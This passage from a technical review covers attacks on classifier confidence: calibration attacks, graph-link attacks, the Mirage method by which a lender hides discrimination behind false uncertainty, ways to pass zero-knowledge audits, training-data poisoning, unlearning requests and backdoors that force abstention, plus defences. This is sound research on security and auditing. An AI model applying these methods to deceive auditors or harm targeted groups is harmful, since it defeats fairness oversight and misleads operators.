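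ACE takes only one step along the gradient, and a large step can overshoot. For VGG16, the black-box attack did more damage with a step of 0.005 than with 0.05 when the system accepted over 60% of images. Galil and El-Yaniv expect an attack with many small steps, like projected gradient descent (PGD), to do better, so their results probably understate what an attacker can achieve.

### Attacks on calibration

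ACE is designed to spoil the ranking of predictions. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) instead studied attacks that make the stated probabilities wrong, and measured the damage by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute ECE, one groups predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the absolute difference between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

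Suppose five predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and four are right, while another five have a confidence of 0.6 and three are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in the first bin and are equal in the second, so the ECE is 0.05.

Obadinma and colleagues tested four attacks. The black-box version of these attacks alters random square patches of pixels and keeps the changes that move the confidence toward the attack's goal. It needs the network's output probabilities, whereas the black-box version of ACE needs only labels. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on 500 CIFAR-100 images with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

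| Attack | What it does to the confidence | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | lowers it on every image | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | raises it on every image | 0.124 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | lowers it if the label is right, raises it if wrong | 0.606 | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | moves it towards a random value for each image | 0.558 | 0.549 |

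Only the maximum miscalibration attack needs the true labels. The random attack does almost as much damage without them, and it is harder to recognise because it does not move all the scores in the same direction.

The overconfidence attack improved the vision transformer's calibration. It raised the model's average confidence from 88.2% to 97.4%, which was slightly closer to its accuracy of 93.5%. ResNet-50 was already overconfident, so the same attack made its calibration worse.

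A budget of 0.05 is ten times the white-box budget in the ACE table, so these results provide little evidence about how small a change is enough. However, Obadinma and colleagues found that the ECE rose sharply even with smaller budgets and then levelled off.

### The highest possible calibration error

The maximum miscalibration attack has a ceiling that depends only on the accuracy, a, and the number of classes, K:

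1. A fraction a of the predictions is correct. The probabilities add up to one, so the largest can't be lower than 1/K. The gap for a correct prediction is therefore at most 1 − 1/K.
2. The remaining fraction, 1 − a, is wrong. The attack can raise the confidence of these predictions to 1, which gives a gap of 1.
3. The weighted total is a × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − a) × 1, which simplifies to 1 − a/K.

For a model with K = 10 classes and accuracy a = 0.9, the ceiling on the ECE is 1 − a/K = 0.91. The simpler attacks have lower ceilings. Raising every confidence to 1 gives an ECE of 1 − a = 0.10, and lowering every confidence to 1/K gives a − 1/K = 0.80. An attack that only raises confidence can therefore do little damage to an accurate model's calibration.

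The ECE ceiling for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 is about 0.99, but the attack reached only 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attempts per image. The attack's objective probably matters too. The attack lowers confidence by closing the gap between the two most likely classes, and the objective can't improve further once they are tied at 0.5 each. If every correct prediction had a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one had a confidence of 1, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the observed value.

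An attack that spreads the probability over all classes can reduce the confidence further. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, show a photograph of a Samoyed dog that a network labelled correctly with 40.1% confidence. After their attack, the network still labelled it correctly, but with 2.3% confidence.

### Lowering confidence is easier than raising it

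Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images on which the network was about 80% or 90% confident, and counted the queries needed to move the confidence by ten percentage points.

| Network and starting confidence | Average queries to lower it | Average queries to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 80% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50, 90% | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| ViT-B/16, 80% | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| ViT-B/16, 90% | 20.0 | 883.7 |

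Part of the difference comes from the softmax function. With two classes, probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 correspond to logit margins of 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. Raising the probability from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore takes a change in the margin 1.5 times as large as lowering it to 0.7, which matches the ratio for ResNet-50. A probability of 1 would need an infinite margin. The softmax function alone can't explain the vision transformer's ratio of over six at 80%.

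Cheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that overconfidence is easier to cause. Their overconfident examples were ordinary adversarial examples, which may change the predicted class, so the two findings don't conflict. Their paper is an unfinished draft with empty results tables.

The asymmetry matters most when the operator reads the score as a probability. An attacker who only wants to change the ranking can succeed by raising the confidence of a wrong prediction from 0.98 to 0.99, if that is enough to rank it above the correct ones.

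### Damage to ranking and damage to calibration

An attack can ruin the ranking of predictions by confidence without harming the calibration, or the reverse. For example, a ten-class model might make 1,000 predictions, 500 with a confidence of 0.9, of which 450 are right, and 500 with a confidence of 0.7, of which 350 are right. Its accuracy is then 80% and its calibration is perfect.

| Change to the scores | ECE | AUROC |
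|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.66 |
| Lower every score by 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Set every score to 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Set correct predictions to 0.1 and wrong ones to 1 | 0.92 | 0 |

Lowering every score by the same amount preserves the ranking of the predictions. An operator with a fixed threshold of 0.75 would accept nothing, but could restore the old performance by moving the threshold to 0.45. Setting every score to 0.8 removes the ranking, so no new threshold could restore the old performance. At a threshold of 0.75, the system would accept all 1,000 predictions instead of 500, and the error rate among them would double from 10% to 20%. A calibration check would not detect the attack, because the ECE would stay at zero.

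An attacker needs no true labels for either of these changes. Reversing the ranking completely does require knowing which predictions are wrong.

Obadinma and colleagues report no measure of ranking, so their results don't show how well a misclassification detector would work after each attack. The maximum miscalibration attack has the same aim as ACE and presumably damages the ranking badly. The effect of the underconfidence attack is harder to predict, because if it pushes all predictions close to a tie, the ranking depends on the small differences in confidence that remain.

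### Detection and defences

Obadinma and colleagues tested whether existing detectors of adversarial inputs could detect the attacks. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance separated ordinary black-box attacks from normal images with an AUROC of 99.8%, but this fell to 89.4% for the maximum miscalibration attack. The AUROC of a detector based on unusual frequency patterns in the image fell from 100% to 71.6%. On traffic signs, the same frequency detector still had an AUROC of 99.0% against the white-box version, so these attacks are harder to detect but still detectable.

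Images altered to attack one network have less effect on another. Underconfidence attacks designed for the vision transformer raised the ECE of ResNet-50 from 0.051 to between 0.10 and 0.20, compared with 0.540 for a direct attack. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also found that attacks transfer weakly between models that answer questions about images.

The table shows the ECE on CIFAR-100 after the maximum miscalibration attack with several defences.

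| Defence | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.568 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.504 | 0.537 |
| Outputs altered to mislead the attacker's search | 0.225 | 0.200 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.137 |

Two of these defences come from Obadinma and colleagues. Training on their own attacks helped only a little and lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 88.1% to 84.2%. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) finds that adversarial training against ordinary attacks does not reliably improve uncertainty for selective prediction.

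Compression scaling, their other defence, had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of six combinations of network and dataset. It is based on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident, and it squeezes all the scores into a narrow range near the top. Squeezing the scores doesn't repair their ranking. For example, if it maps the range from 0 to 1 onto 0.8 to 1, the two errors among the five attacked predictions score 0.99 and 0.98, while the three correct predictions score 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. Both errors still score higher than every correct prediction, so the AUROC is still 0.

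Obadinma and colleagues argue, without testing it, that an operator could still discard the least confident predictions, because the attack often raises the confidence of wrong predictions only a little and much of the original ranking remains.

Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, and Rabanser and Papernot cite research in which it consistently lowered AUROC.

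### Graph networks

The attacks described so far change many pixel values by tiny amounts. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends them to graph neural networks, which classify the points (nodes) of a network partly from their neighbours. In a bank's fraud detector, the nodes might be accounts and the links between them transactions. If the detector wrongly labels a fraudster's account "legitimate", the fraudster could raise the detector's confidence in that label by sending money to trusted accounts. If it labels the account "fraudulent", the fraudster could add a mixture of links that lowers the confidence from 99% to 60%, perhaps too low for an automatic block.

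A link either exists or doesn't, so the attacker can't shrink a change that turns out to be too large. Adding or removing one link may already change the label. When Dang and colleagues adapted the earlier underconfidence attack directly, it failed on 24 of 100 nodes. Many failed attacks stopped before making any change, mostly on predictions with a confidence of about 55%. Their improved attack has four additions:

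- It aims for equal probabilities across all classes instead of a tie between the top two.
- It estimates which links would change the label and avoids them.
- If the label changes anyway, it looks for another link that restores it.
- It keeps several altered graphs in play, so that one bad choice doesn't end the search.

This attack had full access to the model but changed only links to the target node. It succeeded on all 100 nodes and lowered the confidence by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.29 for the simpler attack. Changing links at random also succeeded on every node and lowered the confidence by 0.24 on average. Random changes therefore produced two thirds of the full attack's effect without any knowledge of the model, so these networks' confidence seems fragile even without a skilled attacker.

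The reported calibration errors are much smaller than those for images. On Cora, a citation network of research papers, the ECE after the underconfidence attack was 0.089 with temperature scaling. The highest ECE on any dataset was 0.162. The restriction to a few links may explain part of the difference, but such small errors are hard to reconcile with the fall in confidence. If a well-calibrated model loses 0.36 of confidence on average and keeps its accuracy, its ordinary ECE must rise to roughly 0.36. The study's proofs use a version of ECE that averages over all classes, which gives smaller numbers. If the experiments used it too, the results are not comparable with those of Obadinma and colleagues.

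Dang and colleagues also claim that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. Their formula for underconfidence is the ceiling derived above, a − 1/K, which does rise with accuracy. Their formula for overconfidence must be wrong, because it gives a perfectly accurate ten-class model an error of 0.9 when every confidence is 1, even though such a model is perfectly calibrated. It also predicts errors far larger than the 0.02 to 0.09 they measured under overconfidence attacks.

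## Manipulation by whoever trains the model

The attacks described so far alter an input and leave the network unchanged. Whoever trains the network can instead build misleading confidence into its weights, without altering any inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) studies the lender mentioned earlier, which trains its model to report low confidence for a group of applicants it wants to keep away. Refusing them openly could lead to a discrimination case. Low confidence instead leads to a slow review or demands for more paperwork, which deter many of them, and regulators see few outright refusals.

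### Training a network to be unsure

Their attack, called Mirage, starts with an ordinary classifier that the owner has already trained and calibrated. The owner then trains it further. For inputs outside the chosen group, the training objective is the usual one. For inputs inside it, the objective pulls the probabilities towards an almost flat target:

- correct class: ε + (1 − ε)/C
- every other class: (1 − ε)/C

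C is the number of classes and ε is the extra probability given to the correct one. With 20 classes and ε = 0.15, each wrong class gets 0.85/20, or 0.0425, and the correct class gets 0.1925. The correct class still has the highest probability, so the predicted label stays correct, but a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.19 is below almost any threshold. This is the same target as in label smoothing, with a strength of 0.85 instead of the 0.1 in the earlier example. The owner applies it to only one group.

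Without the target's bias toward the correct class, an accuracy check would reveal the manipulation. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the bias by setting ε to 0, accuracy on the targeted images in one test fell from 92% to 6%.

### Such a network always exists

Rabanser and colleagues also prove a lemma about what an owner can build by hand. Take any feed-forward network and any group defined by upper and lower limits on some of the input features. The owner can add neurons that raise each logit by a chosen amount inside the group and change nothing outside it. For applicants aged 25 to 35, the construction would work like this:

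1. One set of neurons produces a signal when the age is above 25.
2. Another set produces a signal when the age is below 35.
3. A further neuron responds only when both signals are present.
4. More neurons carry its response to the output, where the owner scales it separately for each class.

In the cat, dog and fox example, adding 0, 0.9 and 1.8 to the logits 2, 1 and 0 gives 2, 1.9 and 1.8. The prediction is still "cat", but the MSP falls from 0.67 to 0.37. The lemma does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same, since the same additions would turn logits of 2, 1.5 and 0 into 2, 2.4 and 1.8, changing the prediction to "dog". An owner who wants finer control has to add more neurons, which is why Mirage uses training instead. The lemma is also slightly too strong as stated. These networks' outputs cannot jump at the edge of a group, so the construction needs a narrow band in which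 the additions grow from zero.

The lemma implies that an audit needs more than proof that the lender ran its network correctly, because the false uncertainty can be built into the network's weights.

### Accuracy stays the same and calibration does not

The table shows four of the tests, with the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after the attack. The last column gives the gap between confidence and accuracy in the one bin where Mirage put the targeted group.

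| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, sorted into 20 broad classes | willow trees | 1.0% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace, age group from a photograph | white men | 22.9% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Credit, whether a borrower will repay | under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
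| Adult, whether income exceeds $50,000 | married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |

Accuracy within the targeted groups also changed by less than 0.2 points. The gaps are smaller in the last two rows partly because those tasks have only two classes, so the MSP cannot fall below 0.5.

The reported ECE for CIFAR-100 rose by 0.116, which is more than changes to the willow images alone could cause. Moving one prediction to another bin changes the ECE by at most two divided by the number of predictions, so altering the willows, which are 1% of the images, can change it by at most 0.02. Either the extra training also changed the model's confidence on other images, or the study calculated this ECE differently, so the gap in the targeted bin is better evidence of what Mirage does to a small group.

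### Auditing a model without seeing it

The network labelled 92% of the willows correctly, although Mirage had pushed its confidence in them towards 0.19. Anyone with the model and some labelled data could find this mismatch, but lenders treat their models as trade secrets.

Confidential Guardian, the audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose, gets around this with a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else about it. A cheating prover cannot make a false statement pass, except with negligible probability. The audit also needs a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It hides the model from the auditor and stops the owner from swapping it for another. The audit has four steps:

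1. The owner commits to the model.
2. For every example in a labelled reference dataset, the owner proves that the probabilities came from the committed model.
3. Inside the proof, the protocol sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and adds up the confidence and the number of correct predictions in each bin.
4. The owner proves that the gap between accuracy and average confidence is below a public limit in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

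Suppose one bin holds 100 images of willows, 92 of them labelled correctly, and 25 images that really are hard, 5 of them labelled correctly. The model gives all 125 a confidence of 0.19. The accuracy in the bin is 97/125, or 0.78, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.59 and the model fails.

The lender also has to prove, for each decision, that the confidence it reports came from the model that passed the audit. Otherwise, it could pass the audit and then make up the numbers it gives customers.

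On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per loan record and 0.73 seconds per record in the income data. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that each face photograph would take 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of communication. At these rates, the 9,000 loan records in their reference set would take about an hour, while the 4,741 photographs would take 18 days and about 6 TB of communication. The researchers suggest sharing the work between computers or using fewer reference examples, but fewer examples make the measured gaps less reliable.

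### What the audit can miss

The reference data must include the targeted group. Mirage became much harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group from the data. Even with the whole group removed, the model looked slightly underconfident, probably because the training had also affected similar inputs just outside the group. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect needs broad data, but a lender can target a group as narrow as it likes.

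Models that have not been manipulated can also fail an audit. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall ECE of 0.01 to 0.03. With a limit of 0.03, both image models in the table would have failed before the attack, while the attacked loan and income models would both have passed. Checking every bin separately catches the loan and income models, whose targeted bins were off by about 0.1. The unmanipulated image models would still fail, because the worst bin is always at least as far off as the average. Bins with few predictions can also look miscalibrated by chance. If a bin has 25 predictions, each with an even chance of being right, its accuracy will typically be about ten percentage points from 50%. A failed audit is therefore a reason to investigate, which is how Rabanser and colleagues present it.

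The owner can also make the attack milder. On CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.8, which sets the target for the correct class at 0.81, the ECE was 0.068, hardly above the 0.066 of the model trained without the attack. The gap in the targeted bin was still 0.12. But the group's confidence overlapped much more with everyone else's, so a threshold that rejected the group would also reject more people outside it. A lender willing to lose some other customers could accept this.

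A cleverer owner could pass the audit with perfect calibration. Suppose the lender accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8. It assigns a confidence of 0.75 to 100 targeted applicants, for whom the model is right 95 times, and to 100 applicants who are hard to assess, for whom it is right 55 times. The model is right on 150 of the 200 predictions, or 75%, so the bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy, even though the lender has rejected the whole targeted group. Measuring calibration separately for the targeted group would reveal the manipulation, but only if the auditor thought to check that group. The experiments did not test this strategy.

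*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that owners can also manipulate an audit if they see its data before they commit to a model. They can train on the audit examples with correct labels and surround them with near-copies that carry whatever labels suit the owner. One model passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. Six of the nine published audit methods the paper reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. Confidential Guardian, which two of the paper's authors had worked on, was not one of the nine, but it can use a reference dataset that both sides know, so an owner could presumably keep the model's confidence accurate on those records alone. The remedy is for the owner to commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh data.

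A model can pass the audit and still abstain unfairly. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data. A lender that hasn't manipulated its model's confidence may still send those groups to review far more often than others, and that difference in treatment can itself matter under discrimination law.

### Cheaper proofs and proofs of training

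Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues replace the full proof with spot checks (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, 2026). The owner commits to every intermediate number in the calculation. The auditor then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks the arithmetic at each neuron along it. This cuts the owner's time from minutes to milliseconds, and tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 supported the approach.

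Despite these savings, the checks have drawbacks for this use. They reveal some of the model's internal values, and the formal argument covers only a substitute model that behaves very differently from the approved one. A Mirage model makes nearly the same predictions as the honest version and differs mainly in its confidence for one group, so the checks might not detect a lender swapping one for the other.

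Full proofs are improving too. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) proved in five minutes that small changes to an input could not alter the prediction of a secret network with 2.9 million parameters. Checking the proof took ten seconds. The proof covers only the predicted label, so a calibration audit would still need its own proof.

The owner could also be required to prove that they trained the model in an approved way, which would rule out Mirage's special objective. In 2025, Rabanser and colleagues considered this feasible only for simple models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and combine the proofs into one certificate, starting with cases where only a small added part of the model changes. Proving training is still substantially harder than proving a single prediction, according to *Crypto x AI,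 AI x Crypto* (2026). Even with such a proof, an owner could follow the approved procedure on doctored data, for example by mislabelling some of the targeted group's examples to lower the model's confidence about them. Rabanser and colleagues expect this kind of data manipulation to be harder to control than Mirage and more likely to reduce accuracy.

### Outsiders who poison the training data

People who supply only some of the training data can also manipulate confidence. *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2023) shows how to make a model accept one chosen unfamiliar input that it would normally reject because of low confidence. The attacker adds training examples that create a region of false high confidence around that input. All the added examples have correct labels, so checking the labels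 reveals no mistakes, and the model's overall performance does not suffer. The attacker also doesn't have to alter the chosen input. The attack worked on several image datasets and on a detector of COVID-19 misinformation.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* extends the idea to systems that return a set of possible labels instead of one. A doctor might use such a set to decide whether a prediction needs a closer look. Poisoned training data can distort the set while the predicted label remains correct.

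An attacker can also do damage by having training data removed. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask a company to delete their data, and machine unlearning removes that data's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, consider an attacker who poses as an ordinary data provider and chooses which examples to withdraw. The attacker aims to shift the model's confidence on chosen inputs without changing its predicted labels.

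On CIFAR-10, these requests raised the ECE of the softmax probabilities from 0.100 to 0.338, while deleting random examples left it at 0.100. ECE also rose with deep ensembles, from 0.115 to 0.287, and with temperature scaling, from 0.138 to 0.242. Two defences designed for other attacks, one of them adversarial training, did not prevent the increase either. A company cannot simply refuse the requests, because it may have a legal duty to honour them.

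### Forcing a system to abstain

Some attackers want the system to reject as many inputs as possible. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies systems that use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to the input could alter the label. If the proof fails, the system abstains and passes the input to a fallback, often a person. An attacker who can make the proof fail on demand can overload the fallback.

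The attack hides a backdoor in the network, a learned response to a mark that the attacker can add to images later. In the tests, the mark was a small white square in the corner of the image. An attacker who controls only some of the training data adds marked images with random labels. The network cannot learn a consistent label for the mark, so whenever the mark appears, the network's logits are too close together for the certifier, which needs a clear gap between them.

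A digit classifier trained with poisoned images equal to 1% of the training data behaved almost normally on unmarked images. At a budget of about 5/255, the certifier approved 86.6% of them, against 87.5% without the attack. On marked images, the share approved fell from 88.3% to 15.6%, and to 3.5% in a separate run. Accuracy on marked images also fell from 98% to about 29%, so this version of the attack does not preserve the labels.

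A supplier who trains the whole network can mount a stronger attack. One such network labelled 98.6% of marked digits correctly, but at a budget of about 13/255 the certifier approved none of them, a drop of 95 points. The study's abstract attributes a drop of that size to 1% poisoning, but it comes from this stronger attack.

When the network was trained specifically to satisfy the certifier, the certifier still approved 93.6% of marked digits even at the largest poisoning budget. But these networks labelled only 8.8% of marked digits correctly on average across the budgets, so many of the approved labels must have been wrong, which is worse for the operator than abstaining.

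Suppose an app store screens 1,000 submissions a day for malware. Its system abstains on 10% of them, and its staff can review 150. An attacker puts the mark into a software library that 200 of those apps use, and the system now abstains on 85% of the 200. The staff now have 250 apps to review, 170 with the mark and 80 without, which is 100 more than they can handle, and updates start to pile up. In another example from Lorenz and colleagues, a sticker on a traffic sign makes a self-driving car hand control back to its driver.

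Existing defences against backdoors did little. Two detectors found nothing because they look for a mark that pushes inputs towards one particular class, and random labels don't create that pattern. Removing the least active 75% of the neurons in one layer raised the share of marked digits that were approved from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for unmarked digits. A calibration audit would also miss the backdoor, since its reference data would not contain the attacker's mark. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, and they call for methods that guarantee a limit on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain.

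## Training and certification against confidence attacks

Whoever trains a network can also prepare it for attacks. The standard method is adversarial training, which researchers developed to stop attackers from changing the predicted class. Each training step has two parts:

1. An attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), looks within the perturbation budget for the change to each training image that raises the loss most.
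2. The optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels.

The next step attacks the updated network. With a ten-step attack, each training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

Adversarial training should also give confidence some protection. If an attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.55, the predicted label stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.60, so training discourages the change. Researchers disagree about how much protection this provides.

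### The case that it protects confidence

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that defending against misclassification also secures uncertainty under common attacks. Their theory covers two classes. Suppose 90% of the images that look like a given one are cats. Ordinary training with enough data leads to a probability of 0.9 for "cat". If an attacker can shift the probability by β in either direction, adversarial training leads instead to

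z − β(2z − 1)

where z is the true probability. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, this gives 0.74. Adversarially trained networks therefore tend to be underconfident, and an attacker who wants high confidence has to start from a lower value.

For attacks that lower confidence, the argument is that two-class uncertainty is highest at the decision boundary, where both probabilities are 0.5, and an attack that can't change the label can't reach that point. But it could still lower confidence to 0.51, which is below almost any threshold. The formula also takes β as given, so it doesn't show that training makes the shift smaller. Ledda and colleagues describe the theory as a compass rather than a final account.

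Their experiments are stronger evidence. They took 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection, and used PGD to push the entropy of each prediction as low and as high as possible. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The difference between the two extremes is how much an attacker can vary the entropy. For five networks, the table gives the average of this difference, along with accuracy minus average confidence, which is positive when a network is underconfident.

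| Network | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Average entropy range | Gap, no attack | Gap, confidence lowered | Gap, confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 52.5% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28, one training method | 67.7% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28, another method | 63.9% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.5% | 1.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
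| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 29.2% | 2.27 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Most of the CIFAR-10 networks stayed underconfident even after an attack that raised their confidence. Accuracy under attack does not reliably predict the entropy range. The two WideResNets have the same design and similar accuracy, but one has an entropy range more than twice as wide as the other's. The ResNet-18 has one of the narrowest ranges and one of the lowest accuracies. Before any attack, its confidence is about 39 percentage points below its accuracy, so its range is narrow partly because it is rarely confident.

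Another network had an even narrower range, 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark that result as unreliable. The network's design gives misleading gradients, so the attack may have failed.

### The case that it leaves confidence exposed

Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*, report that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to attacks that lower confidence without changing the predicted class. They introduce two such attacks. One creates a near-tie between two classes, and the other, ConfSmooth, spreads the probability over all classes. In 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and network, their attack did more damage than the best earlier one, often by a wide margin. The datasets included medical images, CIFAR and ImageNet.

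The two studies define the attacker differently. Ledda and colleagues allow the attack to raise or lower entropy and to change the label. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues consider only attacks that lower confidence without changing the label, which fill a radiologist's queue with scans the classifier got right.

Both can be right, because a narrower range may still be wide enough to do harm. With two plausible classes, lowering the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 0.95 to 0.75 raises the entropy by only 0.36, which is about the average range of the better CIFAR-10 networks. If the detector's threshold is 0.8, that change turns an acceptance into a rejection. Going from certainty to an even split between two classes raises the entropy by 0.69, and seven of the eight ImageNet networks had an average range at least twice that large.

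Ledda and colleagues' tables also include no network trained without adversarial training, so they don't show how much of the stability comes from that training. They don't report whether correct predictions still rank above wrong ones, either. In the closest test, the attack raised the networks' confidence on images of unfamiliar classes, which were mixed with CIFAR-10 images. For five of six networks, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart fell from between 82% and 84% to between 64% and 68%. For the WideResNet with the wide entropy range, it fell from 84% to 35%, which is below the 50% expected by chance and means the ranking was inverted.

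Martínez-Martínez and colleagues propose underconfidence adversarial training, which uses their own attacks in the first part of each training step. On CIFAR-10, it resisted all the underconfidence attacks better than the alternatives. Against attacks on the label, it did about as well as ordinary adversarial training, or better, with half as many gradient steps. Obadinma and colleagues had less success with training on calibration attacks, which helped only a little. But underconfidence adversarial training is designed to keep confidence from falling, while an attacker who wants a wrong prediction accepted needs to raise it.

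### Training for low confidence under attack

In 2020, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which aims to make attacked images easy to reject instead of teaching the network to label them correctly. During training, an attack alters each image to produce a confident wrong prediction, and the training target depends on how much the image changed. An unchanged image keeps its correct label as the target. As the change approaches the maximum allowed, the target moves towards equal probabilities for all classes.

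If the target changed linearly with the size of the alteration, an image of a cat altered by half the budget would have a target of 0.67 for "cat" and 0.17 each for "dog" and "fox". At the full budget, all three would be 0.33. The method instead lowers the target for "cat" along a steeper curve. Ideally, confidence will also stay low for larger changes and other kinds of attack, so that an ordinary threshold rejects them.

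Training a network to lose confidence on altered images suits an operator who worries about accepting wrong predictions, but it also helps an attacker who wants correct predictions rejected. Underconfidence adversarial training protects against that attacker, so the choice between the two methods depends on which error does more harm.

### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (July 2026) tries to avoid this choice. It aims for low selective risk under attack at a required coverage. The detector should keep accepting altered images that the network still labels correctly, while the network's predictions on those it mislabels should become uncertain enough for the detector to reject them.

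The method, EV-AT, makes the network output a non-negative number, called evidence, for each class. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are. For example, evidence of 8, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox gives α = 9, 2 and 1. Their sum, the strength S, is 12, and dividing each α by S gives average probabilities of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08.

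Parameters of 90, 20 and 10 give the same averages with ten times the strength. The standard deviation of the cat probability falls from 0.12 to 0.04, so its distribution is concentrated much more tightly around 0.75. With no evidence, α is 1 for every class and all the averages are one third.

EV-AT trains on the sum of two terms, with a weight on the second:

- **The evidential loss** applies to the normal image. Its main part is −log(α/S) for the correct class, or 0.29 for the cat. A penalty also pulls the evidence for wrong classes towards zero.
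- **The alignment loss** applies to the difference between the normal and attacked images. PGD looks for the change that moves the logarithms of the α values furthest, and training penalises that movement.

If no log α moves by more than 0.1, no probability can change by more than a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, so the cat's probability of 0.75 stays above 0.61. Training encourages this stability but doesn't guarantee it on a new image.

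The operator rejects predictions whose average probabilities have high entropy. Both Dirichlet distributions in the example therefore get the same score, although one has ten times the strength. At decision time, EV-AT works like an ordinary softmax classifier with log α as its logits, so any benefit must come from its training.

### Accuracy can rise while the ranking worsens

The study compared EV-AT with six forms of adversarial training on the same networks and data. TRADES adds a penalty when the outputs on the normal and attacked images differ, and IKL-AT uses a refined version of that penalty. The table gives accuracy and the AUROC for ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, for a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation. Both attacks try to change the label, with a budget of 8/255.

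| Training | Normal images: accuracy, AUROC | AutoAttack: accuracy, AUROC | 20-step PGD: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1%, 86.8% | 51.6%, 97.5% | 54.7%, 77.7% |
| TRADES | 84.5%, 79.9% | 52.9%, 93.0% | 56.1%, 77.6% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0%, 81.4% | 56.2%, 93.2% | 59.6%, 77.6% |
| EV-AT | 88.2%, 85.7% | 55.4%, 97.0% | 59.0%, 79.1% |

Under AutoAttack, IKL-AT is 4.6 points more accurate than plain adversarial training, but its AUROC is 4.3 points lower. AUGRC is the sum of a part due to ranking errors, which rises from 0.006 to 0.017, and a part due to accuracy alone, which falls from 0.117 to 0.096. Overall, AUGRC still improves from 0.123 to 0.113. TRADES gains too little accuracy to make up for its worse ranking, so its AUGRC rises to 0.128. EV-AT has the lowest AUGRC, 0.107.

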